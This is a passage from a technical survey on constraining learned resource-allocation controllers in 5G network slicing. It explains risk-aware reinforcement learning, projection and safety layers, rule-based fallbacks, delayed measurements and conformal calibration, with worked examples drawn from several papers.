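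This reward fails if training starts with too few blocks. When every packet is late, one more block shortens the delays, but every packet still misses the deadline. The reward changes only by the penalty for the extra block, so the controller learns to request fewer blocks and eventually none. Tehrani and Alsoliman call this the "unlearnable region". They replaced the reward with one that pushes the number of blocks up more strongly the further the slice is from its target. In their example, both rewards peak at 55 blocks.

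They compared the result with four other controllers in a simulation with changing traffic, where the target was 90 per cent of packets within 5 milliseconds:

| Controller | Average blocks | Packets on time | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the percentile | 56.2 | 89% | 3.0 ms |
| Trained on the mean delay | 54.8 | 75% | 4.9 ms |
| Rule that adds blocks when too many packets are late | 54.7 | 78% | 4.5 ms |
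| Fixed allocation for average traffic | 60 | 72% | 6.0 ms |
| Fixed allocation for peak traffic | 120 | 100% | 1.1 ms |

The controller trained on mean delay met its goal of a mean of about 5 milliseconds, but a quarter of its packets were late. Training on the percentile cut the late packets by more than half while using 2.5 per cent more blocks. The comparison slightly favours the percentile method, since a lower target for the mean would also have produced more on-time packets. But engineers would have had to find that target by trial and error, as they do with a penalty weight.

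Tehrani and Alsoliman also trained a controller on Colosseum, an emulator in which real radios exchange signals by cable while other equipment imitates fading and interference. The controller made a decision every 250 milliseconds for 20,000 steps, or about 83 minutes, and by the end met a target of 80 per cent on time. At the start of training, half of its actions were random, which a live network could not tolerate.

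A percentile constraint is still a constraint on an average, because the probability of a late packet is the expected value of a cost that is 1 for each late packet and 0 for the rest. The problem is therefore still a constrained Markov decision process, with a better choice of cost. The constraint still allows late packets to come all at once, and it treats a packet that is a second late the same as one that is a millisecond late.

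Risk measures quantify how bad the worst outcomes are. The most common is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which at level β is the average of the worst 1 − β share of outcomes. Suppose five of six users miss 1 per cent of their deadlines and the sixth misses 7 per cent. The mean is 2 per cent. At β = 2/3, CVaR is the average for the worst two users, which is 4 per cent. Cutting the sixth user's misses by one point lowers the mean by a sixth of a point and CVaR by half a point, so training to minimise CVaR gives more weight to the user with the worst service than training to minimise the mean.

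Hussain, Gurer and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Safe Hierarchical Learning for Robust eMBB-URLLC Resource Allocation in O-RAN*, combine CVaR with a learned penalty weight. Once a second, an rApp divides blocks and power between a low-latency slice and a broadband slice. Every 10 milliseconds, xApps assign the blocks to users. Training penalises the highest miss rates among six low-latency users, using the same β as the example, and the largest shortfalls in data rate among eight broadband users. A separate penalty on missed deadlines has the learned weight, which rises whenever misses exceed 2 per cent. The actual target is 5 per cent, which leaves some room for the controller to do worse after training.

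In a simulated cell with 24 blocks, the low-latency users missed 1.35 per cent of their deadlines, compared with 3.73 per cent under the best alternative, a fixed scheduler that always reserved half the blocks for them. The three learned alternatives, including SafeSlice, did worse than the fixed scheduler. Hussain and colleagues had to adapt each of them to a different set-up, so the result is weak evidence about the original designs.

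Their controller also has a safety layer that checks each allocation before it takes effect and can move up to two blocks to the low-latency users. The 1.35 per cent therefore results from both training and correction.

Even with both, the controller kept missed deadlines within the 5 per cent target in only 95 per cent of test runs. Ten trained copies went through the same 40 traffic and radio conditions for six seconds each, so the tests covered only four minutes of distinct network time, with the same kind of traffic as in training. The worst-served user missed 4.84 per cent of deadlines on average, but this figure varied so much between copies that at least one copy must have left a user above 5 per cent.

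### What training alone supports

Results like these usually describe a controller's final actions, after any safety layer has changed them. *FAROS* (Eftekhari, Mortazavi and colleagues, 2026) reports both the actions its trained policies proposed and those the controller carried out. FAROS forecasts the quality of service and, for each traffic group, raises or lowers resources by 10 per cent, switches the scheduler, or makes no change. Its reward is a fixed-weight sum of the predicted quality, the improvement in that quality, and a risk score with a weight of −0.1. A rule forbids cutting resources when the forecast is poor or the risk is high.

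Even after training with a risk penalty, the policies proposed a forbidden cut in 16.79 per cent of risky states. A rule-based arbiter replaced every one of these proposals, so the controller made no forbidden cuts. Eftekhari and colleagues describe this result as "enforced by the arbiter rather than learned".

When the same policies ran without the arbiter, they made a forbidden cut in only 6.67 per cent of risky states. This is probably because the arbiter's interventions led the network into states where the policies erred more often. A policy's violation rate can therefore change with the states it encounters, even if the policy stays the same.

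A simple rule with a few thresholds also beat FAROS, bringing 97.57 per cent of risky cases back to normal within ten steps, against 90.56 per cent. The test favoured the rule because its thresholds were matched to the simulated network and that network has no shared budget of blocks. Adding resources to one group took nothing from the others, so the rule never had to choose between groups, which is what makes slicing difficult. Eftekhari and colleagues built the network model from recorded commercial traffic replayed on an experimental platform. They also checked each command separately in a packet-level simulator, but did not run FAROS in a live network.

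None of the other teams tested their controllers in a live network either. Tehrani and Alsoliman came closest, with an emulator. These results suggest that if traffic, radio conditions and load resemble those in training, a controller trained with a constraint will probably break fewer SLAs than one trained on efficiency alone, though it will often use some extra blocks. They don't establish how far this holds on real equipment.

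These training methods don't guarantee that the next decision will respect the constraint. A policy can meet its constraint in training and still fail every time a ship blocks the antenna, if that happens rarely. The policy's output doesn't show which allocations will fail. An operator that needs a limit to hold on every decision has to check each action, as SafeSlice does when it corrects an allocation and OnSlicing, another slicing controller, does when it hands control to a rule-based policy.

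## Correcting or replacing an action before it reaches the network

An operator can put a check between the learned controller and the base station to catch actions that would violate a limit. The check can use projection, which changes an action just enough to respect the limits, or discard the action and let a simpler fallback controller decide. Either method can be added to any trained model. How much it guarantees depends mainly on whether the check can calculate compliance exactly or has to predict it.

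### The nearest allowed action

Projection replaces a proposed action a with the closest action that meets every constraint. Among all allowed actions b, it picks the one that minimises

(b₁ − a₁)² + (b₂ − a₂)² + …

Suppose a cell has 100 resource blocks and the controller proposes 60, 30 and 10 for three slices. Slices two and three need at least 35 and 10. Slice two is 5 blocks short and slice three is already at its minimum, so the 5 blocks must come from slice one, and the projected action is (55, 35, 10). An allocation of (50, 40, 10) would also meet the minimums, but it is further from the proposal. Training has made the proposal efficient, so a small change should preserve most of that efficiency.

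The formula weights all blocks equally. If slice three needed only 5 blocks, the nearest allowed action would be (57.5, 35, 7.5), with slices one and three each losing 2.5 blocks. That is a poor result if slice three serves the port's cranes and slice one serves video. The operator can prevent this by weighting each squared term. With a weight of 10 on slice three, slice one loses about 4.5 blocks and slice three about 0.5.

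If the minimums add up to more than 100, there is no allowed action to project onto. The controller then needs the operator's order of priority for promises that fail the feasibility test.

### Limits that a program can compute exactly

Some limits need no separate correction, because engineers can build them into the last layer of the neural network. A common choice is softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares adding up to 1. Raw outputs of 2, 1 and 0 become shares of 66.5, 24.5 and 9 per cent, so the slices can never receive more blocks than the cell has. To meet minimums as well, the controller can hand out the guaranteed 35 and 10 blocks first and divide the other 55 in those shares, which gives the three slices 37, 48 and 15 blocks. According to *Feasibility-Aware Learning-to-Optimize in Wireless Communication Resource Allocation* (2025), such designs mainly suit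 simple bounded limits, such as those on power or bandwidth.

*Adaptive and Resilient Dual-Layer Resource Slicing for Hovering Aerial Backhaul Networks* (2026) applies softmax at two levels, first to share capacity among airborne platforms and then among the slices on each one. It warns that clipping an excessive allocation after the neural network has produced it can make training unstable. Training estimates how a small change in the output would change the reward. If clipping reduces requests for 110 and 120 blocks to 100, a small change in either request doesn't affect the reward, so training gets no information about how to adjust it.

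Promised data rates are harder to build in, because each link's limit depends on the power of every other link. In 2020, Li and colleagues added a projection block to the end of a neural network that sets the power of neighbouring base stations. They judged the exact nearest point too slow to compute in real time, because it takes an iterative search, and replaced it with a geometric shortcut:

1. Find a set of powers that meets every promised rate with room to spare.
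2. Move in a straight line from the proposed powers towards that set, and stop at the first point where every link meets its target. A single formula gives this point.
3. Scale up all the powers by the same factor until one base station reaches its cap. Every SINR rises, because the noise stays the same.

The two links from the earlier feasibility test, with a cross gain of 0.2 and a promised SINR of 2, can now each transmit at a power of up to 1. The neural network outputs powers of 1 and 0.3, which give the second link an SINR of only 1. If both links transmitted at 1, each would have an SINR of 3.3, so (1, 1) can serve as the target in the first step. Moving towards it raises the second link's power until its SINR reaches exactly 2 at (1, 0.6). The first base station is already at its cap, so the third step changes nothing. The exact nearest point is (0.90, 0.56), so the shortcut loses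 little here.

In simulations of three neighbouring cells, Li and colleagues' neural network always met the promised rates. Comparison networks that they trained with a penalty for missing the rates still missed them in some cases. However, they discarded every case in which the rates were impossible to meet, so the tests don't show what their network would do then.

Alizadeh and Tabassum (2023), in *Power Control with QoS Guarantees*, tried two other ways to put projection inside a neural network. The first adds a layer that solves the nearest-point problem, which requires convex constraints. The second adjusts the output in repeated steps, each in the direction that most reduces the violation. It needs less computation and also works with non-convex constraints. Both are differentiable, meaning that the training program can calculate how a change in the network's raw output affects the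 corrected powers. The network therefore learns to output powers that still give a high total rate after correction. Neither version broke a constraint in their simulations, and both ran faster than the conventional optimisation methods they tested. The simulations are weaker evidence that the second version will always meet the constraints, because a limited number of steps may stop just short of the allowed region.

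For a limit on total power, projection reduces to a short formula. Mohammadzadeh, Cumanan and Ding (2025), in *NOMA Assisted Downlink Power Allocation in Pinching Antenna Systems*, use it for an indoor system in which small antennas along a waveguide serve several users at once. A neural network proposes a power q for each user, and the projected power is

max(q − θ, 0)

where θ is the one number that makes the powers add up to the budget. If the budget is 10 and the network proposes 7, 4 and 0.4, then θ is 0.5 and the users get 6.5, 3.5 and nothing. The sum is now exactly right, and the third user has lost service. Projection enforces only the constraints that engineers give it, and this version contains no minimum rate. In Mohammadzadeh and colleagues' simulations the correction was usually negligible, because they had trained the network on allocations that already respected the budget.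 They kept the projection so that the budget would hold in every case.

Projection can therefore enforce explicit limits as hard constraints, as long as its inputs are right. A base station has an exact value for its own power but only estimates of the channel gains, and all three of these power-control designs assume those estimates are accurate. In the example with two links, the corrected action (1, 0.6) gives the second link the promised SINR of 2. If the cross gain is really 0.3, the SINR is 1.5, and the second link would have needed a power of 0.8 to reach 2. Such errors matter more with projection because it tends to leave the action right at the edge of what is allowed. An operator who doesn't trust the gains has to project onto a stricter target.

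### Dividing a capacity limit among slices

*Constraint-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Resource Orchestration in Mobile Networks* (Liu, Choi and Han, 2021) describes SafeSlicing, a system that shares radio blocks, network bandwidth and computing power among three slices, which together may use at most 80 per cent of any resource. Without correction, the controller's requests ranged from about 20 to 260 per cent of capacity. Clamping would reduce every excessive request to exactly 80 per cent, so exploration would keep producing the same action. SafeSlicing instead passes each request through a second neural network, which spreads the requests fairly evenly between about 18 and 80 per cent.

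On a testbed with one 4G base station and three phones, SafeSlicing used 34.3 per cent of the resources on average and never exceeded the 80 per cent cap. Two other reinforcement learning methods used more resources and exceeded the cap about 12 to 13 per cent of the time. SafeSlicing's second neural network learned to stay below the cap through a penalty in training, which does not guarantee that it always will. Softmax or exact projection would have guaranteed this, but would have limited exploration somewhat.

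Staying within capacity also doesn't protect individual slices. Suppose three slices ask for 60, 36 and 24 blocks out of 100. Scaling every request down by a sixth gives 50, 30 and 20, which fits, but the second slice needs 35. When Liu, Choi and Han (2021) scaled down excessive requests this way in *OnSlicing*, the successor to SafeSlicing, the slices broke their SLAs 3.66 per cent of the time.

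OnSlicing gives each slice its own learned controller and sets a penalty for using each shared resource. When the combined requests exceed capacity, the penalty rises and the controllers revise their requests. Each revision balances the penalty against the change from the original request and the expected loss of service. Coordination took 1.83 exchanges on average and produced no SLA violations. It used about 20 per cent of the resources, compared with 18 per cent for scaling. However, a neural network estimates the expected loss of service, and violations rose to 2.57 per cent when Liu, Choi and Han added random errors to the revised requests.

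### Limits that a model has to predict

Few slices come with a known minimum number of blocks, such as 35. The operator promises a latency, which must be converted into blocks. SafeSlice, by Nagib and colleagues, does this with a learned model and is unrelated to SafeSlicing. Every 100 milliseconds, it decides how to divide the blocks among video, voice and virtual reality (VR) gaming. It handles average latency through the reward and the latency of each step through a safety layer.

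Half of the reward is the share of blocks left unused. The other half scores each slice's latency on a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(c₁(latency − c₂)))

Here c₂ is the latency limit and c₁ sets how steeply the score drops. If c₁ is 1 per millisecond and the limit is 10 milliseconds, a latency of 8 milliseconds scores 0.88, 10 scores 0.5 and 12 scores 0.12. The controller therefore starts to lose reward before latency reaches the limit.

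The safety layer contains a second model, a set of decision trees that predicts latency from each slice's share of the traffic, the proposed allocation and the latency after the previous action. If the predicted latency is within the limit, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the program runs the model on the alternative allocations, keeps those with an acceptable predicted latency and picks the one nearest to the proposal. This is the same projection as before, with predicted limits in place of known ones.

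Nagib and colleagues tested SafeSlice in simulation with recorded VR gaming traffic. They changed the traffic after training, cut the VR latency limit from 10 milliseconds to 5, or did both. They compared SafeSlice with a controller that had the same reward but no safety layer, and with one that used a learned penalty weight. SafeSlice had up to 93.24 per cent fewer steps over the latency limit and used up to 22.13 per cent fewer resources. The saving in resources must be relative to the controller with the learned penalty, since the one without a safety layer used the fewest resources. The controller without a safety layer also broke the long-run latency limit in every type of test. Because it shared SafeSlice's reward, this is good evidence that the safety layer made the difference.

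The safety of the corrected action depends on the latency model. If the model predicts that slice two needs 35 blocks when it really needs 39, the safety layer replaces the proposal of (60, 30, 10) with (55, 35, 10), treating it as safe, and slice two breaks its SLA. The right correction was (51, 39, 10). The search also ends at the nearest allocation that the model accepts, where the predicted latency is usually only just acceptable. A small underestimate of latency is then enough to break the limit.

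SafeSlice's model had a root-mean-square error of 4.42 milliseconds on latencies between 0 and 50 milliseconds. If the errors followed a bell curve with that spread, a controller would need a margin of about 13.7 milliseconds to be right 99.9 per cent of the time, which is more than the 10-millisecond limit itself. The errors may be smaller at low latencies, and Nagib and colleagues report that a perfect latency model did only slightly better in their tests. But SafeSlice did worse when they tightened the limit to 5 milliseconds, which they suspect was due to the model's error.

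The model also learned from simulated data, and real networks can behave differently. In the SafeSlicing experiments, a controller kept latency below 0.73 seconds about 90 per cent of the time in simulation but only 62 per cent on the testbed.

A controller can leave room for error by acting on a pessimistic estimate. *SlicePlanner* (Al-Chaab, Younis and Pompili, 2026) accepts a change only if a low estimate of throughput and a high estimate of latency both satisfy every slice's SLA. If the controller adds an allowance of 5 blocks to the model's prediction of 35 for slice two, the allocation becomes (50, 40, 10), which covers the true need of 39. Slice one loses those 5 blocks even when the prediction is right. Conformal calibration, covered in the next section, is one statistical method for deciding how large the allowance must be.

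SlicePlanner also changes one setting at a time and measures the result. It keeps the change if the measurements improve and otherwise restores the previous configuration. In over-the-air tests with commercial 5G devices, it had up to 86 per cent fewer latency violations than fixed slices and up to 50 per cent fewer than a reinforcement learning controller. Restoring the old configuration limits the damage from a wrong prediction, but users still experience the bad setting until the measurements arrive.

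The choice of replacement also affects recovery. Eftekhari and colleagues compared the arbiter in FAROS with a simpler shield on the same trained policies. Both eliminated forbidden cuts, but with the shield 80.87 per cent of risky cases recovered within ten steps, about ten percentage points fewer than with the arbiter. The arbiter keeps the policy's most likely proposals, removes the forbidden ones and scores the rest by their predicted effect. It replaces the policy's choice only if an alternative scores better by a set margin, and it changed 22.61 per cent of the proposals.

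This comparison favors the arbiter, which predicts the next step with the same formulas that drive the simulation. On a live network, it would have to rely on a model with errors. Eftekhari and colleagues do not treat the filter as a safety certificate. It stops the controller from cutting resources at a risky moment, but a slice can still miss its SLA without any cut.

### Handing control to a simpler controller

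A fallback controller avoids the search for a corrected action. OnSlicing uses a rule-based fallback that its designers prepared beforehand. They tested each slice separately, found which resources affected it most, and searched for the smallest allocation that met the slice's target at each traffic level. The learned controller first imitates this method, then looks for allocations that use fewer resources while the system is running.

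OnSlicing limits how far each slice's service may fall short of its target over a day. It makes a decision every 15 minutes, or 96 a day, and measures the shortfall for each as a fraction of the target. A video slice that gets 20 frames per second instead of 30 has a shortfall of 0.33, and a complete outage has a shortfall of 1. The average shortfall over the day must stay below 5 per cent, so the total must stay below 4.8.

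Before each decision, the program adds up three numbers:

cost so far + μ + ησ

Here μ is the predicted cost of running the fallback for the rest of the day, σ is the uncertainty of that prediction, and η reflects how cautious the operator wants to be. If the sum reaches 4.8, the fallback takes over.

Suppose the video slice has accumulated a cost of 3.0 by mid-morning, μ is 1.0, σ is 0.5 and η is 1. The sum is 4.5, below the allowance of 4.8, so the learned controller stays in charge. A quarter of an hour at 20 frames per second then raises the sum to 4.83, and the fallback takes over. The rule includes the fallback's predicted cost because the learned controller can safely continue only while the fallback could still finish the day within the allowance. Waiting until the slice had used up all 4.8 would leave no room for the fallback's shortfalls.

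Liu, Choi and Han tested what each part of the rule contributes while the controllers were learning:

| Version | Average resource use | SLA violations |
|---|---|---|
| Switches on the predicted total | 29.07% | 0.06% |
| Switches only after the allowance is gone | 30.81% | 0.33% |
| Never switches | 29.64% | 2.94% |
| Switches on a prediction with large random errors | 52.91% | 1.03% |

The last row shows how the method fails when its prediction is poor. The controller used about as many resources as the fallback alone, yet violated more SLAs than the version without prediction.

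After learning, OnSlicing used 20.19 per cent of the resources and the rule-based method used 52.18 per cent, a saving of 61.3 per cent. Neither broke an SLA in that final test. The 0.06 per cent violation rate comes from the learning period, when the saving was smaller.

The testbed had a 4G and a 5G base station and three phones inside a metal cage that blocked outside interference. The three slices carried augmented reality, high-definition video and remote control, with traffic patterns scaled down from an Italian operator's records. The researchers compressed each 15-minute interval into 5 seconds. Learning took up to 100 rounds of 1,000 decisions, which is just under six days at that speed but would be almost three years at one decision every 15 minutes. Liu, Choi and Han acknowledge that learning on an operating network could take weeks or months, and argue that starting from the rule-based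 method makes the wait tolerable.

Their definition of a violation is also lenient. Four complete 15-minute outages have a total cost of 4.0, so an hour without service fits within the daily allowance. The remote-control slice has a reliability target of 99.999 per cent, but the cost measures the shortfall as a fraction of that target. A slice that delivered 96 per cent of its messages all day would have an average cost of about 4 per cent and count as meeting its SLA. For the port's cranes, an operator would have to apply the same switching rule to a much stricter cost, such as the number of late packets, and the allowance would run out much sooner.

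### Switching back, and whether the fallback is safe

In OnSlicing, the fallback keeps control until the end of the day. In one test, the video slice's resource use rose from about 20 to 35 per cent after the switch to the fallback. The risk estimate may then drop only because the fallback is in charge. If the learned controller took over again as soon as that happened and met the same conditions with the same policy, it would probably fail again, and the slice would swing between the two. Waiting until the next day avoids this, but midnight is an arbitrary time to switch back, since the slice gets a new allowance whether or not the conditions that caused the trouble have passed. A better rule would also require that those conditions be over and that the learned controller's proposals have looked acceptable for some time while the fallback was running the slice.

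The switch also slows learning, because OnSlicing trains only on the decisions that the learned controller made itself and discards the rest of the day's data. The controller therefore gets little experience of the situations it handles badly. Liu, Choi and Han accept the slower learning in exchange for fewer violations.

The fallback is not guaranteed to meet the SLA. OnSlicing's rule-based method met every target on the testbed because its designers had tuned it there for the same three applications. A new service or a new building next to the antenna could make its allocations too small. No fallback can meet the SLA when the cell lacks capacity. With a 4G base station, OnSlicing violated 0.66 per cent of SLAs because the link could not carry the peak traffic.

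Capacity becomes a bigger problem if the operator sells the blocks that the learned controller saves. Suppose each slice needs 30 of a cell's 100 blocks under the rule-based method and 12 under the learned controller. The operator could then fit eight slices into the cell, using 96 blocks. When one of them falls back to the rule-based method, it needs 18 more blocks, but only 4 are free. A crowd or a storm is likely to affect several slices at once, and the cell has room for only three on the fallback. To keep the fallback usable, the operator must leave blocks free or fill them with traffic that it can cut off without violating a service-level agreement.

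Nagib and colleagues object that OnSlicing's fallback cannot run in real time because it relies on a grid search, which tries many combinations of settings. The search time is hardly a problem with 15 minutes between decisions, but an xApp may have only a tenth of a second. Engineers can run the search in advance and store the results in a table, as long as the table covers the conditions that arise. SafeSlice's own search has a similar limit. Three slices that divide a cell in steps of 5 per cent have 231 possible allocations, which a small model can check quickly. Five slices that divide 273 blocks have 240 million, which is too many, so a safety layer that tests each candidate has to use coarse steps or few slices.

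### Late measurements

All these methods act on delayed measurements of the network. Wu, Farooq and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this on an O-RAN testbed in *Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning for O-RAN Control under Stochastic Reward Feedback*. When they cut a block allocation to zero, the reported data rate stayed up for a while before it fell. Packets waiting in queues, the scheduler's timing and the reporting cycle all add delay, which varies from moment to moment.

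The delay first causes trouble in training, because if the effect of an action shows up three decisions later, the training program credits it to the wrong action. Wu and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the delay and matched each reward to the action that had caused it. In simulations with delays modelled on their testbed measurements, this cut latency violations by up to 25 per cent compared with the same algorithms without the correction.

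SafeSlice's latency model can go wrong in the same way. If the port's slice goes from 20 to 30 blocks and the next report still shows the earlier latency, the training data will pair 30 blocks with a latency that 20 blocks caused. The model will then underestimate how much extra blocks reduce latency. Correcting the timestamps in the training data solves only part of the problem, because the safety layer still checks each new action against outdated queue data. It may allow a cut in the crane slice's blocks just after a burst of commands has arrived.

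Simple rules can overreact to old reports. Suppose a slice has 20 blocks and needs 30, and a rule adds 5 blocks whenever the latest report shows too much latency. If each change takes three decisions to show up in the reports, the rule keeps adding blocks until the slice has 40. A rule that removes blocks in the same way when latency is low would remove too many, and the slice would miss its latency target.

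Late reports delay the switch to a fallback. With three costs missing, OnSlicing's sum may be as much as 3 too low. A cautious program could count every missing report as a complete failure, but with a daily allowance of 4.8, three missing reports would often trigger the fallback unnecessarily. Three reports are unlikely to be missing at once when decisions are fifteen minutes apart, but an xApp that decides every 100 milliseconds would constantly have this problem even if its reports were only 300 milliseconds late.

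Reports that late also add to the case for reserving capacity beforehand. If the port's cranes can keep working for only 90 milliseconds without a command, they have already stopped by the time the controller receives the first sign of trouble. The base station's scheduler can enforce a fixed quota without waiting for the RIC or relying on recent measurements, though the quota still has to be large enough.

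## Statistical guarantees around a black-box model

The controller sets a slice's quota from a forecast, so the quota may fall short of what the slice turns out to need. Conformal calibration methods use a model's past errors to set a margin with a known failure rate. They treat the model as a black box, so an operator can apply them to an xApp from another supplier without retraining it or seeing its code. *Conformal Calibration* (Simeone, Park and Zecchin, 2025) applies these methods to wireless networks. Before deployment, the operator puts margins around the model's predictions or tests the model's settings. During operation, a program adjusts the margins after each error.

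### A margin from past errors

Suppose an xApp forecasts how many resource blocks the port's crane slice will need in the next interval. The operator collects 19 cases that the model did not see in training and subtracts each forecast from the number of blocks the slice really needed. In order of size, the errors are

−5, −4, −3, −3, −2, −2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 9

For a margin that is enough at least 90 per cent of the time, the operator takes the 18th error, which is 6 blocks. If the next forecast is 24 blocks, the prediction set (the range of values to prepare for) is everything up to 30. The xApp reserves 30 blocks to cover the worst value in the set.

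The margin is the 18th smallest of the 19 old errors because the next error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all 20 are ranked. It exceeds the margin only if it lands in one of the top two places, which has a 2 in 20 chance. With n old errors and an allowed failure rate α, the margin is the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

This argument doesn't depend on the quality of the model. A poor model makes larger errors, so the margin grows and the slice reserves blocks that broadband users could have used, but the failure rate stays within 10 per cent.

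The guarantee is harder to keep when the model predicts the effect of the controller's own action. SafeSlice's safety layer, for example, is more likely to accept an allocation if the model has underestimated the resulting latency, so the model's errors are worse on accepted allocations than on a random sample. The operator would have to calibrate on allocations the safety layer had chosen.

### A better score allows more power

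Simeone and colleagues consider an unlicensed device that shares a band with a licensed receiver and must limit the interference it causes to that receiver. If the device treats its forecast of the channel gain to the receiver as exact, it breaks the limit whenever the actual gain is higher. With a prediction set, it picks the highest power that keeps interference within the limit even at the largest gain in the set.

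Their limit applies to average interference, and the worst-case plan can also guarantee a limit on that average. Suppose the device keeps interference at or below 0.02 for every gain in the set, the set misses the true gain at most 10 per cent of the time, and the power cap keeps interference below 0.1 even then. Then the average is at most 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.03.

The power this leaves depends on the score, the formula that measures how far a forecast is from the truth. Suppose that half the time the path to the receiver is steady and the gain is within 0.01 of 0.02. The other half of the time, an obstacle may be about to move, and the gain will be within 0.01 of either 0.02 or 0.10. A model that outputs a single best forecast gives 0.06 in the uncertain cases and is off by up to 0.05. The 90 per cent margin is therefore close to 0.05, and the device must add it to every forecast, including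 the steady ones. If interference must stay below 0.03 for every gain in the set, the device can transmit at a power of 0.03/0.07 = 0.43 in steady conditions and 0.03/0.11 = 0.27 in uncertain ones.

The same model can instead generate several plausible futures, with the error measured as the distance from the truth to the nearest one. If the samples include both outcomes, the error is at most 0.01 in either situation. In uncertain conditions the prediction set becomes two narrow ranges around 0.02 and 0.10, and the device still transmits at 0.27. In steady conditions the device can transmit at 0.03/0.03 = 1, more than twice the earlier power, with the same 90 per cent guarantee.

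In their own experiment, Simeone and colleagues compared the two kinds of score on one fixed predictor. The score that uses several samples allowed markedly higher power.

### Testing settings before deployment

A learned scheduler may not produce a forecast that an operator can put a margin around, but the operator can usually change its settings, such as how evenly it treats users or how much power it uses. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method for approving such settings. For each candidate, the null hypothesis is that its true failure rate is above the limit. The operator deploys only a setting for which the test data reject that hypothesis, so a setting that merely looks good on a few trials doesn't pass.

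Suppose the port's operator tries five sizes of reserve for the cranes with 2,000 independent trials of each. The failure rate must be at most 5 per cent, and the operator accepts a 10 per cent chance of approving any setting that is really worse. Each setting gets a p-value, which bounds the chance of a result this good from a setting that breaks the limit. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) uses a formula based on Hoeffding's inequality,

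p = exp(−2m(α − r)²)

where m is the number of trials, r the observed failure rate and α the limit. If r is above the limit, p is 1. Since each trial here either fails or succeeds, the operator can also calculate the probability exactly from the binomial distribution.

| Blocks reserved | Failures in 2,000 trials | p-value, Hoeffding | p-value, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 24 (1.2%) | 0.003 | below 0.0001 |
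| 35 | 40 (2%) | 0.03 | below 0.0001 |
| 30 | 60 (3%) | 0.20 | below 0.0001 |
| 25 | 80 (4%) | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 120 (6%) | 1 | 0.98 |

Five tests give five chances of a wrong approval. The simplest remedy is to divide the 10 per cent by five and require a p-value of 0.02 or less, but with Hoeffding's formula only the 40-block reserve then passes. If the operator instead fixes the order of the tests beforehand, from the largest reserve down, and stops at the first failure, each test can use the full 10 per cent, and the 35-block reserve passes too. With the exact p-values, the same procedure approves every reserve down to 25 blocks, so the operator can lend out ten more blocks than with Hoeffding's formula, with the same trials and the same guarantee.

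Testing every setting equally often also wastes trials on poor ones. Simeone and colleagues describe an adaptive version that works like a series of bets against the null hypothesis. The stake starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.05 after each success and by 0.05 after each failure. If the setting fails 5 per cent of the time, the stake stays at 1 on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 10 is at most 10 per cent. If the first 48 trials all succeed, the stake passes 10 and the operator can approve the setting without further trials. With these multipliers a single failure removes 95 per cent of the stake, so practical versions place smaller bets.

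The comparison of the two versions used a scheduler with one setting for fairness and one for power. Each version had to certify a latency limit for high-priority users with at most a 10 per cent chance of error, and then find the approved setting that served the other users most efficiently. With the same amount of data, the original version led to much less efficient settings and could not certify any latency limit below 7 milliseconds, whereas the adaptive version could certify lower limits.

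### How much data high reliability takes

With only 19 cases, the margin for 95 per cent reliability is the largest error, 9 blocks. For 99 per cent, the rule requires the 20th of 19 errors, which does not exist, so the prediction set has no upper end and the xApp would have to reserve the whole cell. In *SPARC* (2024), which uses conformal prediction to control moving agents, the prediction region is also infinite when there is too little calibration data. A finite margin needs at least 1/α − 1 cases.

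An operator can test the reliability of a finished controller by running n independent trials. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below p, the operator needs enough failure-free trials to bring this chance down to 5 per cent.

| Reliability | Cases for a finite margin | Trials without failure, for 95% confidence |
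|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 29 |
| 99% | 99 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 99.999% | 99,999 | about 300,000 |

A single failure during the trials raises the last figure to about 474,000.

The two columns differ because the guarantee of a conformal margin is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have collected. With 99,999 cases, the margin is the largest error among them, so it is too small if those cases happen to include no very large errors. The chance that it fails more often than once in 100,000 decisions is 0.99999 to the power of 99,999, or about 37 per cent. If the operator collects 300,000 cases and still uses the largest error as the margin, that chance is 5 per cent.

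A cell that makes one decision every 100 milliseconds produces 300,000 cases in 8 hours and 20 minutes. These cases are far from independent, because the same ships and weather affect thousands of decisions in a row. If a cell produces an effectively independent case only once a minute, collecting 300,000 of them takes 208 days. The operator can pool data from several cells if they are alike, but a new version of the model has different errors and needs fresh data.

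### When live conditions differ

The ranking argument assumes that the next error is no more likely to be large than any of the old ones. This assumption, called exchangeability, holds for independent cases from unchanging conditions. It fails if the operator calibrates in calm weather and the port then has a storm. Two applications that the operator calibrated separately can also break it by changing each other's conditions.

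Yoo, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Wireless AI via Meta-Learned Context-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, give a bound on the damage:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − d

Coverage is the probability that the prediction set contains the truth. The distance d measures how much the frequencies of inputs differ between the calibration data and live use, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). A distance of 0.001 hardly matters at a 90 per cent target, but at 99.999 per cent it lowers the guarantee to 99.899 per cent, which allows about a hundred times as many failures. The highest reliability targets therefore need both the most data and the closest match to live conditions.

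One remedy is to weight the calibration cases. If 20 per cent of the old data came from moving users and 80 per cent of the live traffic does, each moving case counts four times and each stationary case a quarter. Calculating the exact weights requires knowing the conditions in both the old data and the live traffic. Yoo and colleagues estimate the weights by training a classifier to distinguish data from different contexts, using descriptions such as location and mobility. Once trained on enough contexts, the classifier can estimate weights for a new context before the operator has any data from it.

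The tests used real 5G measurements and a model that sorts traffic into four types. The method was calibrated on data from users driving in mixed areas and applied to stationary users in residential areas. Ordinary conformal prediction missed its coverage target. With an allowed failure rate of 10 per cent, the weighted version met the target with an average of 1.26 types per set. A cruder alternative, which lowers the allowed failure rate by an estimate of d, needed 1.54. In a simulated receiver with bursts of interference, ordinary conformal prediction failed 15.1 per cent of the time against a target of 10, and weighting brought the rate back to the target.

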